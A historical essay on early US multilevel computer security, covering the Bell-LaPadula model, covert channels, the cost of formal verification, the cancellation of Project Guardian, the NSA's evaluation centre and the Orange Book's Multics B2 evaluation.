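The star property, or "no write down", is needed to stop the Trojan horse. "No read up" alone does not prevent the officer's sorting program from copying a top secret file for a colleague with only a secret clearance, because the program reads the file at the officer's level and the colleague opens a copy labelled secret. Under "no write down", the kernel refuses to make the copy, because the program has top secret material open and the destination is only secret. The program can still write to another top secret file, but the colleague cannot read it. The kernel does not need to detect that the program is hostile. Rules for paper documents had no equivalent, because they trusted a cleared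 officer not to copy secrets into an ordinary file.

The star property lets a program at the confidential level write to a top secret file that it is not allowed to read. This leaks nothing, but it could damage the file. The two rules protect only secrecy, and MITRE developed a separate model for integrity, which was the main concern of banks.

Designers also had to relate the abstract model to a real computer. Bell and LaPadula acknowledged this difficulty in the introduction to a 1976 report, included in UC Davis' *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I*. They therefore matched the model's terms to the parts of Multics and adapted the model's detailed rules to the Multics kernel that engineers were then designing.

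### What the Basic Security Theorem proves

Bell and LaPadula also proved what they called the Basic Security Theorem. A system's *state* at any moment includes who has access to what and the level of every subject and object. Each request either changes the state or leaves it alone. According to the theorem, a system is secure if and only if its first state is secure and every change of state preserves the simple security property, the star property and compliance with the table of permissions.

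The argument is by induction. If the first state is secure and no change can turn a secure state into an insecure one, then every later state is secure. A designer therefore only has to check that each kind of request leads from a secure state to another secure state, rather than examine every sequence of requests that users might make. Schell told his Air Force readers that the design of a kernel that followed the model was "penetration-proof", even against attacks that its designers had never considered.

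In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory published an objection based on an imaginary "System Z", which responds to any request by lowering every subject and object to the lowest level. After the first request everything is unclassified, so nobody can read up or write down, and every later state obeys the rules. System Z therefore satisfies the theorem, even though every user can now read files that were top secret.

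MacKenzie and Pottinger say it is controversial whether System Z refutes the model. A defender can argue that the rules depend on labels being meaningful, and that a system which strips the labels from its own files no longer follows the policy the rules are meant to enforce. A critic can reply that the theorem contains no such condition. Either way, a proof that every state is secure doesn't show that labels change only for good reasons, so someone has to check that separately.

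### Two demonstrations on two machines

In 1974, MITRE had a small kernel of about 20 routines and 1,000 instructions running on a PDP-11/45. The team verified the underlying model mathematically but relied mostly on careful engineering and extensive testing to check that the code followed it. A tiger team tried to break in and failed. Schell mentioned this only in passing, because he argues in the same article that a failed attack is no evidence of security. The prototype ran in a laboratory, and its builders had not tried to make it fast.

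Honeywell added security labels to Multics, along with the checks that the model required. Schell reported that this slowed the system by less than 1 per cent, and that the demanding users at the Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon noticed little inconvenience. Honeywell later included the feature in its commercial product. But the checks were scattered through the existing supervisor, which was still too large to verify.

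The Air Force's useful system followed the rules but was too large to examine, and its kernel, though small enough to examine, did little. From 1974, a project at MIT, with support from Honeywell and the Pentagon, tried to find out how far engineers could simplify the Multics supervisor.

The team found that many parts of the supervisor depended on each other in circles. The part that moved pages of data in and out of main memory relied on the part that switched the processor between programs. That part kept some of its records in segments, so it relied on the part that managed segments, which in turn relied on the part that moved pages. An auditor could not verify any one of these parts without assuming that the others worked correctly. The team worked out a structure without circular dependencies, so that an auditor could start at the bottom and check one module at a time. It also moved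 some functions that did not need special privileges out of the kernel.

Even so, Schroeder and colleagues wrote that techniques for proving programs correct could not handle a system of this size and would not for the foreseeable future. They proposed to prove some components, have at least two small teams of experts read every statement of the code, watch the system in daily use, and have a tiger team try to break in. They did not expect any one of these to be convincing by itself. They concluded that verifiable kernels "may someday be feasible". Two years later Schell wrote that the basic technology was "well in hand".

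### Programs that had to break the rules

The star property soon interfered with ordinary work. A shared computer usually has a program called a *print spooler*, which collects documents from all the users and sends them to the printers. It has to read top secret documents, so it runs at the top secret level. When somebody prints an unclassified document, the spooler must place it in the queue for an unclassified printer. This is a write from top secret to unclassified, which the star property forbids. The kernel cannot check whether the spooler is only passing on what it received.

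Designers exempted the spooler from the star property rather than build separate printing arrangements for each level. They called it a *trusted subject*, a program that is allowed to break the property because people rely on it never to mix information from different levels. MITRE's work on the PDP-11/45 convinced its researchers that the original property was, in Bell's words, "overly simple". Programs that backed up files or connected the machine to a network needed similar exemptions.

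Each exemption added to the work of verification. An attacker who could trick the spooler could use it to move secrets to a lower classification level, so somebody had to prove the spooler safe as well as the kernel. The kernel and the exempt programs together make up the *trusted computing base*, which grew quickly. On SCOMP, a secure minicomputer that Honeywell built, the kernel had about 10,000 lines of code and the trusted programs outside it had another 10,000. DEC's VAX kernel had almost 50,000 statements, nearly as many as there were lines in the Multics supervisor, which had seemed too large to audit. Statements and lines are not strictly comparable, but few people could claim to analyse a program of that size completely.

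Electronic mail fit the model even worse. An officer's mailbox may hold messages at several levels. Once he has opened a secret message, the kernel must treat his mail program as holding secret material and stop it from writing an unclassified reply. According to Lipner, the Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment showed that a system based on the Bell-LaPadula model was "almost unusable", and difficult to use securely, when people had to handle messages at several levels. He adds that critics also found a theoretical problem, because such systems were impractical without exceptions, and the exceptions removed the model's guarantee that secrets would stay where they belonged.

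### Leaks that the rules did not cover

A kernel can also leak information even when every program obeys the rules. The rules cover reading and writing objects, but programs that share a computer affect each other in other ways. In 1973 Butler Lampson, a researcher at Xerox, introduced the term *covert channel* for passing information through these side effects. Specialists in the defence agencies already knew of the problem.

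A file lock is enough to create a covert channel. Suppose a Trojan horse with access to top secret files is running on the same computer as an accomplice's program that has no clearance. Both programs can read a certain unclassified file, but only the accomplice's program can write to it. To keep the contents from being garbled, the computer prevents one program from writing to a file while another is reading it.

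The attacker sets both programs to divide time into tenths of a second. In each interval, the Trojan horse reads the file to send a 1 or leaves it alone to send a 0, while the accomplice's program tries to write to the file. The accomplice's program records a 1 if the computer refuses the write and a 0 if the write succeeds. Neither program has read up or written down, yet the secret crosses at ten bits a second. At eight bits per character, a page of 1,000 characters takes 800 seconds to send, or a little over 13 minutes.

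Other channels use timing. A top secret program can keep the processor busy until a chosen moment, and a program at a lower security level can work out that moment from when its own turn begins. When many people are using the machine, their activity disturbs the signal, and the attacker needs more elaborate encoding to get a message through.

Designers could close some channels by giving each program what looked like a private copy of the shared resource, but this often slowed the computer badly for legitimate users. An SDC team building a kernel for IBM's System/370 mainframes concluded that it could only reduce the channels to "acceptable bandwidths".

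The acceptable rate depends on the secret. If designers slow the lock channel from ten bits a second to one bit every ten seconds, leaking the page takes more than 22 hours instead of 13 minutes. But leaking a 56-bit encryption key still takes less than ten minutes, up from under six seconds, and whoever has the key may be able to read a great deal else.

A 1976 analysis also showed that no procedure can decide, for every possible protection system, whether it is safe. The problem is equivalent to the *halting problem*, the question of whether an arbitrary program will ever finish, which no algorithm can answer in every case. Designers could still analyse particular systems, so the result did not make secure computers impossible.

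In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI International, a research institute in California, proposed a stricter definition of security called *noninterference*. It requires that nothing one group of users does with certain commands affects what another group can see. If the first group is cleared for secrets and the second is not, the lock channel violates this condition, so the definition covers covert channels without a separate analysis. Critics thought it worsened the conflict between security and usefulness because it forbade even more of what people wanted shared computers to do.

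### The price of proof

Schell's claim that the design was penetration-proof depended on the kernel following the model exactly. Testing could not show that it did, for the reasons Anderson's panel had given, so the kernel's supporters turned to *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a design or program meets its specification. This was already an active field of academic research by 1972. Researchers wrote software to help with the proofs, but people had to guide it at almost every stage.

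The Encrypted Packet Interface, a network security program of more than 4,000 lines, was one early project that reached its goal. The team proved its code with Gypsy, a verification system from the University of Texas. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, two specialists, William Young and John McHugh, later used the project to estimate that highly trained people could produce perhaps two to six verified lines per working day, and thought that fewer than 200 such people existed.

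These rates make it possible to estimate what it would have cost to prove the code of larger systems.

| Software | Approximate size | Person-days at two to six lines a day |
|---|---|---|
| PDP-11/45 demonstration kernel | 1,000 instructions | 170 to 500 |
| Encrypted Packet Interface | 4,000 lines | 670 to 2,000 |
| SCOMP kernel and trusted programs | 20,000 lines | 3,300 to 10,000 |
| VAX kernel | 50,000 statements | 8,300 to 25,000 |
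| Multics supervisor before simplification | 54,000 lines | 9,000 to 27,000 |

At 250 working days a year, the VAX kernel would have needed 33 to 100 person-years. If all 200 specialists had worked on nothing else, they could have finished in two to six months, but DEC would then have changed the product. These figures are rough, because lines of code are not equivalent across languages. They may also be too low for the larger systems, since the rate comes from a program less than a tenth the size of the VAX kernel, and the parts of a larger program interact in more ways. For comparison, the Air Force panel had reported 10 to 15 person-years of work on one unsuccessful round of patches. Money alone would not have solved the problem, because there were too few specialists to hire and training more would have taken time.

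Because of these costs, researchers had to choose what to prove. Walker, who ran the Pentagon's computer security programme, described a secure system as a chain of steps. People choose a security policy, write a detailed specification that obeys it, write a program that follows the specification, and use a compiler to translate the program into machine code for the hardware to run. He considered the specification and the program the riskiest links. Nobody could yet verify a compiler, so he recommended testing compilers rigorously instead. This left systems open to the compiler attack that Karger and Schell had described in 1974.

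A *design proof* shows that the specification obeys the security model, and a *code proof* shows that the program does what the specification requires. In 1985 the Defense Department's final evaluation criteria, the Orange Book, required only design proof, even for the highest rating. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had created the theorem prover behind much of the early security work at SRI, wrote that a program with a verified design deserved no trust until somebody had also proved the running program. They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code and an unrelated team wrote the specification, and called the practice a "travesty of mathematical proof".

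Peter Neumann, who had worked on Multics and later on secure systems at SRI, defended proofs about designs. He argued that proofs about code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that researchers would gain most at first by looking for design flaws. He thought it unrealistic to prove everything from the hardware up, because by the time an evaluation was complete the manufacturer would be three or four versions ahead.

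Experience at SDC gives some support to each side. Clark Weissman, who had led the work on ADEPT-50 there, recalled that on one early network project the programmers could not understand the formal specifications, let alone prove anything about them. SDC then gave the job to skilled mathematicians, who worked apart from the programmers. The programmers got ahead of the mathematicians, who ended up deriving the specification from the program. A proof about such a specification could hardly guide the design, which was the danger Boyer and Moore had described.

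On Blacker, a later system for protecting a military network, SDC taught the programmers the formal notation and had the proof team review the design documents and the code. The reviewers found many problems early, as Neumann had hoped. The work was still slow, and on average the team wrote and proved each specification about three times before it was satisfied. People who understood both the proof and the program produced better results, but they were the scarcest resource.

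### What became of the large projects

SRI began its Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) in 1973. The team set out to design a complete operating system instead of a kernel because they thought a kernel tied its designers too closely to one security model. The full specification filled 400 pages. Their security model added integrity rules to those of Bell and LaPadula. The researchers did much of the work of proving that the specification obeyed this model, but they completed only some of the proofs about the code. In their 1980 report, they suggested that PSOS might stand for "potentially secure operating system", since someone might one day be able to prove both the design and the program.

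Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) took the opposite approach. They spent less effort on specifications and tried to verify the low-level code of a kernel that would let Unix run securely on a PDP-11. They verified 35 to 40 per cent of the code and never finished, although they maintained that they could have done the rest with enough resources. The rates in the table make this claim plausible, but the part they finished may have been the easier part. No research team published a proof of a complete general-purpose kernel's code until the seL4 project did in 2009.

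The Defense Department wanted Autodin II to be a network for daily use that could carry data of several classifications. In late 1976 it chose a team led by the telegraph company Western Union, which proposed to use a security kernel and formal verification. A rival team, which included the contractor for the research network Arpanet, had proposed little more than adding encryption to a similar network. The department's request for proposals had not properly defined "kernel" or the verification requirements, and the parties went to court over the meaning of "formal specification". The system gained its security certification two and a half years late. In 1982 the department cancelled it, partly because of worries about cost and about whether the network would survive an attack, and returned to the encryption approach.

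The cancellation of Autodin II is weaker evidence against kernels than it seems, because the contract was vague and the network had other problems. But the project suggests that kernels were not ready for a government purchase. Four years after Anderson's panel had made the kernel the centre of its plan, buyers and builders could not agree on what a kernel was or what counted as a specification.

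The Pentagon also paid for two systems that would have let customers keep their existing software. KSOS was a secure operating system compatible with Unix, and KVM was a kernel for IBM mainframes. In 1980, Walker expected both to be ready by the end of the year. By 1990, the government had not given either one a high security rating.

### Schell's verdict and Lipner's

The two men best placed to judge this work disagreed about it. Schell, who had proposed the kernel and managed the Air Force programme, argued in 1979 that past work had clearly demonstrated the feasibility, performance and usefulness of kernels, and that only a lack of technical understanding and clear policy held them back. The Air Force had ended the programme by then, and he wanted it to resume. The Charles Babbage Institute's *Col. Roger R. Schell (USAF, ret.) Interview* (2012) also covers the companies he led after leaving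 the Air Force, which sold high-security systems based on the same ideas.

In 2015, Lipner wrote that the Orange Book had diverted researchers and companies into "blind alleys", including mandatory security and formal models of it. He had helped to start that work. According to the Hertz Foundation's profile *Steven Lipner*, he managed the MITRE teams that developed the Bell-LaPadula model and the PDP-11/45 kernel.

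Schell was mainly judging whether a computer could enforce the rules, and Lipner whether the rules suited what people did with computers. The demonstrations partly support Schell, since they showed that a small kernel could work and that the checks need not slow a large system. He went too far when he treated these results as proof that a full-scale kernel was within reach, because nobody had yet built one that was both small enough to verify and useful for general work. His claim that the design was penetration-proof also didn't account for covert channels and depended on programs that nobody had proved correct.

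Lipner's criticism is strongest for work such as electronic mail, where information has to move in both directions. At the Pentagon data centre, the programmers' models moved up to the analysts and the results had little reason to move down, so the star property caused users little trouble. Lipner cites informal reports that mandatory controls were useful there. He does not list the reference monitor among his blind alleys, and his objections to rigid labels do not apply to its principle of checking every access in a small, protected core.

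The Multics kernel could have been the best test of the proposed remedy, because it would have combined a verifiable core with a full operating system and users who needed it. By October 1976 the engineering experiments were complete and most of the formal specification was written. The Air Force then suspended the work, which Schell estimated would take about four more years and another $10 million to finish.

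## How the research lost its sponsors

### Who paid for Project Guardian

Project Guardian was the plan to rebuild Multics around a kernel. Its funding was not secure. According to Lipner, Schell assembled money from the Air Force, ARPA and Honeywell, and engineers at Honeywell, MIT and MITRE did the work. Honeywell was also to build the SCOMP, a minicomputer with its own kernel that would connect the mainframe to its terminals.

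ARPA had paid for the original development of Multics at MIT. Honeywell needed income, and according to Multicians, a history site about the system, the Air Force's contract for security labels suited Multics technically and "came with money we needed". The Air Force had the most pressing need for security, but its headquarters never fully funded the project. Schell recalled decades later that he had to collect small sums from whichever programmes had an interest in security.

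The Air Force had dropped a secure system before. Several defence programmes had considered using ADEPT-50, the experimental system that SDC built with ARPA's money. In 1969 a review sponsored by the Air Force found the system's risks and limitations too great and advised the Air Force to look at other research projects or commercial products. The programmes lost interest and SDC's work ended. Schell's future employer, the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division, and its advisers at MITRE had supported that advice, but seven years later a similar decision went against them.

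### The order of August 1976

The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, had been following the problem through the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, a set of command centres, warning systems and computers that the Pentagon wanted to link together. In July 1975 the auditors told the Secretary of Defense that nobody could make the operating system on these computers secure, and suggested Multics as one alternative. In April 1976, after learning that the Air Force might end its security research, they wrote again. The Pentagon's director of telecommunications and command systems replied on 10 June that the Air Force planned to pay for the work through fiscal year 1981.

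The plan lasted about ten weeks. The auditors' follow-up report, *Multilevel Computer Security Requirements of the World Wide Military Command and Control* (Shafer, 1978), traced the reversal to a different Pentagon office. On 4 August the Director of Defense Research and Engineering told the Air Force to defer $1.3 million of its research budget for the coming year. On 23 August Air Force Systems Command ordered Schell's division to end its multilevel security programme because the command lacked the money to continue. The Air Force had already spent more than $9.1 million on the programme.

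The Air Force was short of money, but that does not explain why it chose to cut this research. Schell pointed out in his 1979 article that the Air Force also ended parts of the programme that still had funds. Karger and Schell add that the work was cheap by Pentagon standards. They also report wide support among its intended users in all three services, but those users did not control the budget.

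### The case for stopping

Most of what is known about the other reasons comes from Schell and Lipner, whose work the Air Force ended. Lipner reports that some senior Air Force executives believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. They reasoned that if customers needed secure computers, they would pay for them, and a manufacturer would build them without a government programme. These executives could point to time-sharing, which ARPA had helped to start and companies were now selling.

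Schell replied that companies and the armed forces had different problems. A company can sue over wiretapping, so it has less need to make wiretapping impossible. The Air Force has to prevent the theft of its secrets because, as he put it, "we cannot sue the KGB". He expected industry to be slow to improve security, and doubted that its products would ever meet military standards against deliberate subversion. Honeywell at first told the Air Force that Multics was already secure enough, which supported his view.

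MacKenzie and Pottinger suggest that Schell's superiors may also have been unconvinced that the Air Force alone should pay to solve a problem that belonged to the whole Defense Department. This was a reasonable objection, but no other part of the department had taken on the work. Weak support at the top of the Air Force also made it harder to keep the support of Congress.

Some officials wanted evidence that an enemy had broken into an American military computer. Schell thought such evidence was practically impossible to obtain, because a competent intruder leaves no trace. His article opens with an imaginary KGB officer telling his colleagues that the Americans have found a solution, have stopped working on it, and will not resume until they catch somebody. The officer warns them not to let the Americans find any examples. Schell compared the situation to Germany's use of the Enigma cipher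 machine in the Second World War, when the Germans wondered how the Allies knew where their submarines were but kept trusting the cipher.

The Enigma case shows that a lack of known break-ins is poor evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that anyone was reading the Air Force's files. An official who fully accepted the argument could never refuse money for protection against an undetectable enemy. Schell's better evidence was how easily tiger teams got in and the known scale of Soviet efforts to intercept communications.

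Schell also remembered a series of objections from the Pentagon's research office, which reviewed the budget every year. Its officials first told him that nobody could build a kernel, then that they had not seen one running, and then that it would not work in practice. Finally, they argued that even if he succeeded, a secure shared computer would be useless because time-sharing wasted computers. Schell gave this account many years later, and his side had lost the argument. The last objection was partly right, because falling hardware prices were weakening the financial case for sharing a machine, but people still needed to share data.

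The financial case was also less clear than Schell made it. He wrote that, according to several estimates, the Air Force would recover the cost of development by avoiding dedicated machines. At Anderson's cautious figure of $3 million in savings a year, the remaining $10 million would have paid for itself in a little over three years of use, if the kernel worked and the Air Force adopted it widely. The engineers at MIT were unsure that anyone could verify a kernel of that size. An official with a fixed budget could fairly have judged this a gamble, although the sum at stake was small.

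### What the Air Force gave up

The Air Force broke up most of the team and lost the people who had experience of security on large computers. ARPA took over some of the technology and a few of the staff, but its own experience was mainly with small machines. Shafer estimated that ARPA might need several years to reach the level the Air Force had already reached. The Army and Navy, which had been waiting for the Air Force's results instead of developing their own, continued to use dedicated machines, periods processing and system-high operation.

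The command network also had to run at system high. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff tested six of its computers linked together in September 1976, they ran all six that way. Schell quoted a military official as saying that poor security would keep the 35 large computers in one such network from ever truly serving the purpose the military had bought them for.

Within months the Pentagon began to change its mind. In December 1976 a panel of the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board concluded that multilevel security would become increasingly important to the Air Force. In February 1977 the research office that had demanded the savings, now under an acting director, recommended a strong programme in computer security and asked the Air Force for a plan. The division's new plan promised gradual progress on parts of the problem but did not directly address large general-purpose computers, which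 had been the focus of Guardian.

Shafer blamed the Pentagon's division of responsibility. One office had endorsed the research, another had caused its cancellation, and two services were waiting for a third to finish it. He recommended that a single office under the Secretary of Defense control all research on computer security and approve every service's requirements. His diagnosis fits the dates well, but his claim that the programme could have solved the command network's problem has less support. The Air Force's labelled version of Multics worked in a controlled setting up to top secret. The network needed protection for information above that level, and nobody had finished the kernel that might have provided it.

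### How secrecy hid the evidence

Officials who asked for proof of the danger, and companies that might have paid for protection, saw little of the existing evidence. The classified Ware report was the first example.

Schell tried to avoid the same fate for the Anderson report. The acquisition officers he worked with saw classification as an expense that had to be justified, and he wanted industry and universities to work on the problem. He recalled having several hundred copies printed and mailed as soon as the panel signed the report. The next day the NSA telephoned to say it had decided the report was classified, but the copies were already on their way to readers with and without clearances.

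The results of particular attacks were harder to publish, because managers whose systems had failed did not want the details made public. Karger and Schell held back their own report on Multics until Honeywell had repaired the flaws. Honeywell meanwhile issued a press release saying that the Air Force had found some problems, that Honeywell had fixed them all, and that the Air Force now "certified" the security of Multics. According to Karger and Schell, this was untrue, and Honeywell had not obtained the clearance its contract required. They could no longer find copies of the release in 2002, so this account of it relies on their memory. *Fortune* magazine then printed a somewhat sensational account of the break-in, and a textbook retold it in a form Karger and Schell barely recognised.

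A buyer in the mid-1970s could thus find a manufacturer's reassurance or a good story more easily than a technical account. The government restricted even favourable evidence. When it finished its formal evaluation of Multics in 1985, it released the full report only to its own agencies and their contractors, so a bank with no government contract could learn the rating but not the reasons for it.

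Secrecy was never complete, and anyone who wanted to know that shared computers were weak could find out. Ware and Peters had spoken at a public conference in 1967, the Anderson report circulated freely, and the *New Yorker* published careful articles on the Multics attack. But a manager choosing between two products could not learn how easily a tiger team had broken into each of them. That information might have led managers to buy the more secure product.

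### Who should own the problem

The NSA was the obvious agency to take over, but its way of working did not suit the task. In communications security, its experts decided which device the government needed, gave a company detailed instructions, and required it to keep the work secret. Secrecy made sense for codes, because even general knowledge of how a cipher machine works can help an enemy. This way of working dated from the First World War, and success in the Second had given it great prestige.

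Computer security developed partly in universities, where researchers needed to publish. Its practitioners also hoped to prove systems secure, and George Jelen, an NSA officer, pointed out in 1985 that secrecy would serve no purpose if a system were provably impenetrable. He also noted that communications security, the older field, had matured during a war against a foreign enemy, while computer security had to win trust after Watergate, when many Americans feared their own government most.

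The NSA kept a low profile. Its research staff paid for SRI's PSOS project and served on Anderson's panel, but researchers with NSA grants could not name the source of their money, and NSA employees at technical meetings normally could not say where they worked. The NSA was the agency most able to convince manufacturers that the danger was real, but it rarely spoke to them in public.

Stephen Walker wanted a more open arrangement. He had moved from the NSA to ARPA in 1974 and kept research money flowing when Guardian collapsed. In 1978 he joined the staff of the Secretary of Defense and started the department's Computer Security Initiative. The older plan was for the government to write specifications for secure computers and ask contractors to build them. Walker's initiative instead asked ordinary computer companies to build security into their normal products, which a government centre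 would then examine and rate. Manufacturers disliked this less than building to government specifications.

Walker first suggested an autonomous office inside the NSA, but found no support. Early in 1980 he began circulating a plan for a centre that would serve the whole government, funded by the Commerce Department as well as Defense. He considered placing it at the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency within Commerce that advised federal departments on buying computers. He argued that the centre would have to persuade companies, whereas the NSA was used to instructing them.

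In August 1980 Walker explained this to the NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman. Inman listened quietly until Walker mentioned the Commerce Department, then pounded his desk. "I will never let that happen," he said, and threatened to go to the President. To Walker's surprise, he then became conciliatory, asked about the earlier proposal for an office inside the NSA, and offered to support it. Walker did not know that Inman had already privately agreed on this outcome with Walker's superior, Assistant Secretary of Defense Gerald Dineen.

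The compromise put the centre inside the NSA but separate from the division for communications security. It opened in 1981, with Schell as deputy director, to write criteria for secure systems and evaluate commercial products against them. Walker did not get the civilian home he had wanted for the centre, but he did get open dealings with industry, at least for a while. The NSA gained a field it had been slow to enter, and it had acted decisively only when another agency might have taken it. In 1985 the NSA merged its computer and communications security work, and by 1990 it had also absorbed the centre's research and evaluation.

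### The Computer Security Act

The question of civilian computers came back in 1984, when President Reagan signed a directive that made the NSA's director responsible for the security of government computers and communications. The directive also covered sensitive but unclassified information and encouraged the agency to advise private companies. In 1986 the President's national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a definition of "sensitive" that included economic, financial, industrial and agricultural information.

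Supporters of secure computers had a commercial reason to welcome a wider role for the centre, because few customers outside defence wanted products with high ratings. The government renamed it the National Computer Security Center in 1985, partly to reach civilian agencies and businesses. But the change looked to civil libertarians like a spy agency taking control of civilian information. Congress objected too, and the administration withdrew Poindexter's policy in 1987.

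The Computer Security Act of 1987 made the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, responsible for security standards on federal computers that held sensitive but unclassified information. The Bureau was to draw on the NSA's technical advice, and agencies had to write security plans and train their staff. The Act gave the Bureau part of the job that Walker had wanted for it seven years earlier, but most of the expertise remained at the NSA. In 1989 the two agencies agreed to set up a joint working group with half the seats each, and critics complained that this let the NSA back into decisions Congress had taken from it.

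The Act protected civilian agencies from military control, but it did not define what a secure computer should do for private companies. The National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991) identified the lack of a clear security policy for general computing as a major obstacle to better systems. The Defense Department had set out its rules for keeping secrets, but nobody had written rules for other needs, such as holding individuals accountable or dividing a task between two employees to prevent fraud. The committee proposed writing a set of generally accepted principles, 24 years after Ware noted that civilian networks had no common authority.

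### Export controls

The NSA had further reasons to be cautious about highly secure computers. A computer that kept Soviet spies out of the Pentagon would also keep the agency out of any foreign ministry that bought one. Foreign sales would also let adversaries examine the computers for weaknesses. The government therefore restricted exports of the most secure systems, while the centre inside the NSA was urging companies to build them.

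The State Department applied strict export controls to operating systems with one of the Orange Book's two highest ratings. Lipner, who had moved from MITRE to DEC and managed its VAX kernel project, called the controls "extremely onerous" and expected them to interfere with sales even to close NATO allies. The controls were one of the reasons DEC never brought the kernel to market. A company that wanted to sell one product worldwide could avoid them by aiming for a lower rating.

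The rules also applied to the software that researchers used for proofs. Walker had made verification the main technical investment of his initiative because he thought the spread of secure systems depended on it most. The centre approved three sets of tools for use in its evaluations. It then required the researchers to convert them to run on Multics, while computing was moving to stand-alone machines, and the approved tools became subject to export controls. Walker complained to the NSA's management that the conversions used up everyone's energy without advancing the technology, and that the restrictions then kept people from seeing or using the results. He said the people who ought to be promoting the technology were killing it, and compared the tools to oak trees with vines growing up around them.

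## The Orange Book and the failed market for high-security systems

### Ratings instead of contracts

The centre inside the NSA rated commercial products instead of paying anyone to build secure ones. One practical reason for the Pentagon to prefer this was that its special-purpose systems became harder to maintain as manufacturers dropped the hardware and the original developers moved on, according to Schaefer, who joined the centre as chief scientist in 1982. A company with many customers would keep its product working for all of them. The centre would examine products free of charge and put those that passed on an Evaluated Products List, which companies could use in their advertising and purchasing officers could use in their specifications.

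The new approach filled a gap in the Anderson panel's 1972 plan, which had hardly considered companies that designed for a broad market and treated the government as one customer among many. Lipner could not establish exactly when or why Walker changed course. Walker did not mention the change in his oral history. A colleague traced it to a 1977 workshop, but the workshop's report did not call for rating commercial products.

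The centre's leaders expected companies to start by getting their existing products rated at C2, the class for a carefully run commercial system. Companies would then add security labels to reach B1, which the staff called "mandatory access control training wheels". Customers would find the labels useful and ask for more, and the companies would go on to build the strong systems of class B2 and above. This depended on commercial customers as well as the armed forces wanting mandatory controls, because the government alone was too small a market to pay for the strong classes.

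### A ladder or a menu

The people who wrote the criteria disagreed about how to arrange them. A MITRE report proposed that a company should choose from separate lists of policies, mechanisms and kinds of assurance to suit the product's intended use. A system that only processed predefined transactions, with no remote users, might not need everything that a general time-sharing system needed. Schell, who had worked in military procurement, objected that purchasing officers knew how to write specifications but not how to compare security designs. He said they needed a short list of classes in strict order, so that they could ask for one class "or higher". He won the argument, and his colleagues numbered the classes like bond ratings, which left no room to add a weaker class at the bottom of a division.

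The first public draft appeared in May 1982. Comments from industry and government filled several file drawers, and the centre published the final criteria in August 1983, in the orange cover that gave them their name. The table shows what each class added to the one below it, along with the example intended for it in 1982.

| Class | Main requirements | Example in 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None: for products that fail to meet any higher class | – |
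| C1 | Users log in, file owners can limit access, and the system protects itself from users' programs | Unix |
| C2 | The system holds each user individually accountable, logs security events, and clears old data from storage before reusing it | Security add-ons for IBM mainframes, including RACF |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control cover a defined set of users and files | Honeywell's GCOS, as modified for the military command network |
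| B2 | Mandatory control covers everything outside the trusted computing base, with a formal policy model and an analysis of covert storage channels | Multics with security labels |
| B3 | The trusted computing base is minimal, resists tampering and meets the requirements for a reference monitor | Multics as Project Guardian would have rebuilt it |
| A1 | A formal proof shows that the design satisfies the policy model, and the maker protects the product during delivery | KVM, KSOS and SCOMP |

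The hardest step was from B1 to B2. A company could reach B1 by adding labels to a finished product, but a B2 system needed a deliberate internal structure that few existing products had. Early drafts also included an A2 class, which required proofs of the code as well as the design. The published Orange Book omitted A2 because nobody could meet it.

Each class combined security functions with a degree of assurance, so a buyer could treat the rating as a single measure. The rating also determined how wide a range of classification levels a machine could handle at once. A B3 system, for example, could handle confidential, secret and top secret data together, but not unclassified data as well.

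The Orange Book expected labels to become common, and this affected even B1, the entry class for labeled systems. The 1982 draft did not require a B1 system to enforce the star property, so a Trojan horse could still have copied a secret into an unclassified file. The final version restored the rule so that programmers would not have to write applications for one set of rules at B1 and another at B2.

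### How the centre evaluated Multics

Multics should have been an easy case, since the B2 requirements were written with it in mind, and most people involved expected it to pass. Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation* gathers recollections from people on both sides and shows what an evaluation involved.

The formal evaluation began in December 1982. A company normally signed an agreement with the centre and sent it a package of design documents. The evaluators then had to convince an NSA review board that they understood the system well enough to judge it. With Multics, the team at first dealt only with Honeywell's federal sales organisation, which was not involved in development. Olin Sibert, a Multics specialist the team had hired as a consultant, had to explain where the engineers worked.

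A B2 system needed a formal model of its security policy and a design that followed the model. David Bell, then at the NSA, agreed to look at Honeywell's documents. He found nothing to connect the design with the model he and LaPadula had written, so he volunteered to make the connection himself. He went through the system's functions and listed the rule or rules each one carried out. Honeywell's engineers told him where he had misread the system and which functions he had missed, and the two sides exchanged drafts until they agreed.

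The evaluators attacked the system between February and July 1984. They listed possible flaws, read the code to see which were real, and wrote programs to test some of them. Sibert was confident they would find nothing serious, but after the first day of discussion he wrote an attack that hid a fake directory entry inside the name of a link to a file, which let him create his own gate into the most privileged ring. He demonstrated it the next day.

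The team proposed 106 possible flaws, explored 84 and confirmed 70. About a quarter of the confirmed flaws were exploitable, and five would have let any logged-in user take over the system. Most were simple programming errors and none was a design error, so Honeywell could correct them quickly. But the result supported Schell's old argument against relying on repairs, because Honeywell's developers had known about the Air Force's attacks on Multics for ten years and had still left these flaws.

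Tests of the security functions in the summer of 1985 found about 72 more flaws, most of them harmless. The team worried more about features that the criteria required but Multics lacked, such as a record of successful accesses to files. Sibert recalls that the evaluators made many compromises to finish and relied on Honeywell's promises to do more testing and documentation later.

The centre awarded the B2 rating in September 1985, nearly three years after the formal start, and published its full report in June 1986. That month, the manufacturer cancelled Multics and closed the Cambridge laboratory that had developed it, so the promised work never happened.

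### Disputes over words

The centre's evaluators had to apply terms that the Orange Book did not define precisely. Class C2, for instance, required control over access to "named objects", with files and programs as examples. Programs on the same computer can also exchange messages through channels that the operating system provides. If such a channel counted as a named object, the company had to add access controls and logging to it; otherwise, the existing product might pass. Evaluators and companies also argued about whether the login and logging rules applied to operators in the machine room, who could pick up a tape or a printout by hand.

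The authors had not noticed the problem because they had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary. When evaluators asked what a phrase meant, the authors often disagreed. They had also removed the example systems from later drafts, so evaluators had no agreed C2 or B1 system to compare a product with.

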